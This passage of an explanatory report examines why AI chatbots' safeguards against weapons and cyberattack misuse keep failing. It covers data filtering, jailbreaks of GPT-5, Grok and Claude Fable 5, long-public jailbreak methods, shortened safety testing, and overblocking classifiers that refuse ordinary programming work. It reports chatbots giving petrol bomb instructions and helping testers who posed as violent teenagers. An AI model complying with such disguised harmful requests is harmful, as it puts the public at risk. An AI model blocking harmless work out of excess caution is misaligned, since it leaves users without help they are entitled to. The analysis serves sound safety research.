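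*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that these findings come from selected models and settings. They fit the idea that training changes refusals more readily than knowledge, but they don't prove that safety as a whole is just a filter added at the end.

A more direct way to test the idea is to build a model that never learns the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this by training fairly small language models from scratch on filtered data. In the strict version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats, which came to 8.42% of the main collection. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and let some of them back in. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

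The filtered models did much worse on the filtered-out biology but as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train them on the missing material, using up to 300 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added afterwards. This is good evidence that ordinary safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, where an attacker can recover it, and that filtering the data before training works better.

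However, the filtered models could still use harmful information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. Many commercial chatbots can search the web, so a company that removed the knowledge from its model would still need other safeguards. Removing every document with two suspicious words presumably also removes some biology that a medical student would want. The researchers measured knowledge mostly with test questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A much larger model might also be better able to work out what it hadn't read.

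Leftover knowledge explains why jailbroken answers are often good, as the UK AI Security Institute found, but not why one chatbot answers and another refuses. GPT-5 presumably knows at least as much about explosives as GPT-5-mini, yet the jailbreak NBC News used worked only on the smaller model. Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama also refused, and it is unlikely that all four knew too little chemistry to help.

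### A purpose that nobody can verify

Batalis, the biotechnology researcher who reviewed answers for NBC News, described a student writing a term paper who asks how viruses spread in a subway car. A terrorist could ask the same question, and she thought it extremely difficult to build a chatbot that always tells the two apart. GAO gives the same difficulty as the reason misuse is possible.

A pharmacist who gets a strange request can ask for a prescription, look at the customer or telephone a doctor. A chatbot usually has only what the user has typed, and the user may be lying. Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its rules for risky cybersecurity work, where the same task can be a crime or a paid security test. It says the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. In July 2026 it expected to block such tasks until it had better ways to limit them to people it knew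 to be legitimate.

OpenAI conceded in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model's safety document, that training focused on refusals can be brittle when a user hides the purpose of a request. This was a main reason it moved to safe-completion, which focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of whether the user seems honest. The reasoning is sound because detailed instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, so withholding them from everyone removes the need to guess who is asking.

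OpenAI reported that safe-completion made answers safer, particularly on subjects with both good and bad uses, and made the remaining failures less severe. But GPT-5 still gave petrol bomb instructions within a day of its release, and OpenAI's staff later found step-by-step guides to more serious hazards. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) suggests that newer models still have the problem. The paper compares answers to the same task when its apparent purpose is harmless, ambiguous or malicious. Models that looked safe on average often handled these versions inconsistently, and some identified a request as needing caution but didn't answer it cautiously.

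GAO's tests fit this explanation well, since its investigators posed as ordinary customers and Anthropic didn't dispute that lying about a purpose can work. The CNN and CCDH tests count against it. Testers posing as teenagers gave the chatbots clear signs of violent intent, and most of the chatbots helped anyway. Those chatbots failed to act on evidence in the conversation, which is a different fault from being deceived by a plausible lie. Claude did better, so a chatbot can make at least some use of such evidence.

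Better attention to context would have helped chatbots recognize the harmful intent of the fictional teenagers, but it can't do much about a careful attacker, who won't reveal a motive.

### Useful and dangerous knowledge

Companies could avoid many of these judgements by blocking whole subjects, but they mostly don't, because the same subjects are useful to doctors, engineers and people who find unlabelled chemicals at home.

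The best-documented recent example involves software rather than weapons. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon researchers bypassed them and got the model to identify weaknesses in software. According to *AISN #76*, a newsletter from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, this reportedly led the US government to restrict the model on 12 June. The order covered foreign users, and because Anthropic couldn't check nationalities quickly, it suspended Fable 5 for everyone until 1 July.

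Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak exposed little of value to an attacker, because several weaker models could find the same weaknesses and finding them is a routine part of defending software. The company had deliberately set its filters to block many probably harmless requests, to be more certain of catching the harmful ones. According to the company, the Amazon researchers got through only requests that were blocked as a precaution, not dangerous ones.

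Anthropic has an obvious interest in that interpretation, although outsiders could repeat the comparison with other companies' models. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but this stricter protection also interrupts more ordinary programming work.

Among the weapons cases, this conflict best fits CNN's questions about buildings and knives. It also fits some questions about poisons, since parents and nurses need to know what is toxic. It does little to excuse instructions for building a nuclear bomb. Very few customers have a legitimate need for complete instructions for a chemical weapon either, so xAI could have blocked those instructions when it released Grok 3 without much loss to chemists.

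### Protection for some models and some weapons

The UK AI Security Institute found that companies' safeguards are strongest in certain products and against biological weapons misuse. Protection can differ widely even under a single brand name, as it did with GPT-5. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with two main models, a fast one for most questions and a slower one that reasons before it answers, and software called a router chose between them.

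OpenAI tested both main models, a reasoning model and a fast one, with known jailbreaks and had another model grade the answers. The reasoning model gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of requests about non-violent crime and 0.1% of requests about violence. The fast model's rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, no better than the 6.3% and 4.5% of its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI had made considerable progress on safety, but a customer with an ordinary question might not benefit from it. As a precaution, OpenAI also switched on stronger safeguards for biology and chemistry in the reasoning model.

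NBC News doesn't say which of the two main models produced the 20 refusals it recorded. If they all came from the reasoning model, readers can infer little about the fast one. NBC's results for the other OpenAI models still support the general explanation, because an older model and a smaller one both did much worse than the flagship.

The hazards in the table only partly fit the idea that companies guard the most dangerous subjects most heavily. Ordinary explosives appear often, as one would expect. But chemical and biological weapons appear often too, partly because testers look for the most alarming results. Mindgard's finding about Kimi could mean that Moonshot protected biology poorly. Cisco's reported success against ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini is harder to explain that way, because the companies behind all three say they guard biology heavily. Unless the chatbots gave only general answers,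 their protection had gaps even on this heavily guarded subject.

### Published methods that keep working

Fire and colleagues began with a jailbreak posted online more than seven months earlier. Many of the leading models they tested were still vulnerable to it, and they developed it into the universal jailbreak in the table. They then contacted several companies. Some never replied, and others said such problems fell outside their bounty programmes and suggested another channel.

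Amadon had received much the same answer from OpenAI's programme in September 2024. One redirection may have been reasonable administration, but when several companies give that answer about a method that has been public for months, it looks more as if nobody was clearly responsible for fixing the problem. Fire and colleagues don't name the companies that failed to respond or publish a success rate for each model, so readers can't tell whether the neglect was widespread or mostly limited to a few companies.

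Attackers have many old jailbreaks to try. NBC News mentions thousands that are publicly documented, and Fire and colleagues counted about 141,000 members in one online forum devoted to jailbreaks. Many of these methods have presumably stopped working, but an attacker loses little by trying them. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks gives a technique the maximum score for ease of discovery if it is already public. The scale covers cyberattacks, but the logic applies equally well to weapons, because an amateur who can copy a method doesn't need the skill to invent it.

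Companies can fix known vulnerabilities, as later cases such as the failure of GAO's published prompts show. Anthropic announced its repair to Fable 5 only 18 days after the government's order. But a graduate student who reports a jailbreak by email has no government pressing for a repair.

Old jailbreak methods explain the failures of 2025 better than those of 2026, at least for hosted products from the largest companies. They remain a serious problem for open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Blocking a method is of limited use if a variation still works, as FAR.AI's results suggest.

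### Less time to test

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers had to check new models for dangers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that the company had allowed six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but now gave some testers less than a week. The word "reckless" came from a current tester. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, also connects the change to fears of a race between developers.

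Outside testers described similar pressure a year later. Some told Axios that they had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). They often shared one connection to the model and quickly reached its usage limits. Companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", said Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Testers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to ask for more time or publish an embarrassing result.

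GAO adds that, more generally, developers' incentives favour performance over security. A company that releases a better model a month early gains customers at once, whereas the benefit of another month of testing is harder to see because it lies in preventing a scandal.

Grok 3 best fits the explanation that hurried releases cause these failures, because xAI added its safeguards after releasing it. OpenAI's o4-mini may be another example. It came out in the same month as the *Financial Times* report, and NBC News found that a simple jailbreak nearly always worked on it. But OpenAI received NBC's findings well before publication and still hadn't fixed the weakness in several models, so hurried releases can't be the whole explanation.

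GPT-5 is evidence that short testing schedules are not the only cause of these failures. Testers spent about 5,000 hours on it, yet security firms jailbroke it within a day. A short schedule probably harms repairs more than the search for weaknesses. Working full time, 125 people could complete 5,000 hours of testing in a week, but they couldn't find a weakness, wait for engineers to retrain the model, and attack the new version several times over in that week.

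A slow or careful launch doesn't guarantee a good result either. Anthropic doubled the staff working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before its release by moving people from other teams, and still faced a reported bypass within three days. Not all releases have become faster. Later that June, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the US government had asked for time to evaluate it. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the normal process.

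### Is the weakness inherent, or do companies invest too little?

There is a strong case that the weakness is inherent. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it wrote that making any AI model completely resistant to jailbreaks is "probably impossible." In its February 2025 account of its first classifiers, the company noted that researchers had described attacks of this kind more than ten years earlier, and that it knew of no fully robust model of this type in commercial use. GAO reports that the US standards agency NIST and others reached the same conclusion about AI systems in general. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

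The government testers have no motive to persuade the public that an unbreakable chatbot is impossible, whereas an AI company might, since that belief makes its failures easier to forgive. Anthropic has also put more visible effort into the problem than most of its rivals. If money alone could produce an unbreakable chatbot, some company should have come closer by now.

Anthropic observes that all software has security flaws, yet people still use online banking. But it adds that engineers can usually find and patch an ordinary software flaw more easily than a jailbreak.

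The differences between chatbots support the argument that the failures recur because companies invest too little in safety. The products share the same basic technology, so an inherent weakness should affect them all. But NBC's jailbreak failed on GPT-5 and on four rivals' models, and LBC got from Grok what it couldn't get from other popular chatbots. In CNN's tests, Perplexity assisted every time, while Claude usually refused. The UK AI Security Institute attributes such differences mostly to companies' effort rather than to their models' capabilities.

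Progress over time also supports this reading, because the protection around the models changed much more than the underlying technology. In May 2024 the Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, tested five models. *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* (Villegas, 2024) reports that basic jailbreaks got past the safeguards, and that models sometimes gave harmful answers even when the testers made no special effort. By late 2025 the Institute's experts needed more than seven hours to break the best-defended system on biological questions.

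NBC's five sets of refusals are limited evidence, however, because other testers later succeeded against ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Such mixed results would be expected if each model has different weaknesses.

The two explanations are compatible. An inherent weakness explains why no company has reduced the risk to zero, while investment affects whether an attacker needs five minutes or a week, which matters a great deal when most potential attackers are impatient amateurs. On the present evidence, underinvestment accounts for more of the public cases. LBC succeeded in under five minutes, NBC News used one simple prompt, and CNN's testers don't seem to have needed a trick at all. In each test, at least one competing product did much better, so existing methods could have prevented the failures.

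GAO's results are the best evidence for the opposing view. Patient non-specialists got past working safeguards at four large companies. Those companies might have done better if they had guarded against requests about explosives and the power grid as carefully as requests about biology, but nobody has tested that.

Besides money and staff, "investment" includes a willingness to inconvenience users. Any company could quickly make its chatbot much harder to jailbreak by refusing everything that sounds like chemistry, and Anthropic's over-cautious prototype classifiers showed how well that can work. So some apparent neglect is a decision about how much to inconvenience honest users. Reasonable people will disagree about where to draw the line for petrol bombs, but few would defend tolerating as much risk with pathogens.

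Future tests could show how much harder investment can make jailbreaking. If the expert time needed to break the best systems keeps rising as companies spend more, the inherent weakness may matter little in practice. If it levels off at a day or two despite more spending, companies will have to rely more on monitoring to catch attackers, or on leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Institute's comparison of two systems is too small to show which will happen, and the evidence on Fable 5 is also inconclusive. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for it at the end of June 2026, but by then the public had been able to use it for only three days.

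Even generous spending on safeguards by the leading companies wouldn't restrain a competitor that didn't care about safety. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that follows AI companies' safety measures, told NBC News that an equally powerful model without guardrails would "inevitably" appear, and he called for an independent regulator. The UK AI Security Institute worries that more and more developers will be able to build a model with any given ability, because the cost of doing so has fallen quickly. A regulator could require a minimum level of protection from companies that sell to the public, but it would have much less power over an open-weight model that a developer in another country had already released.
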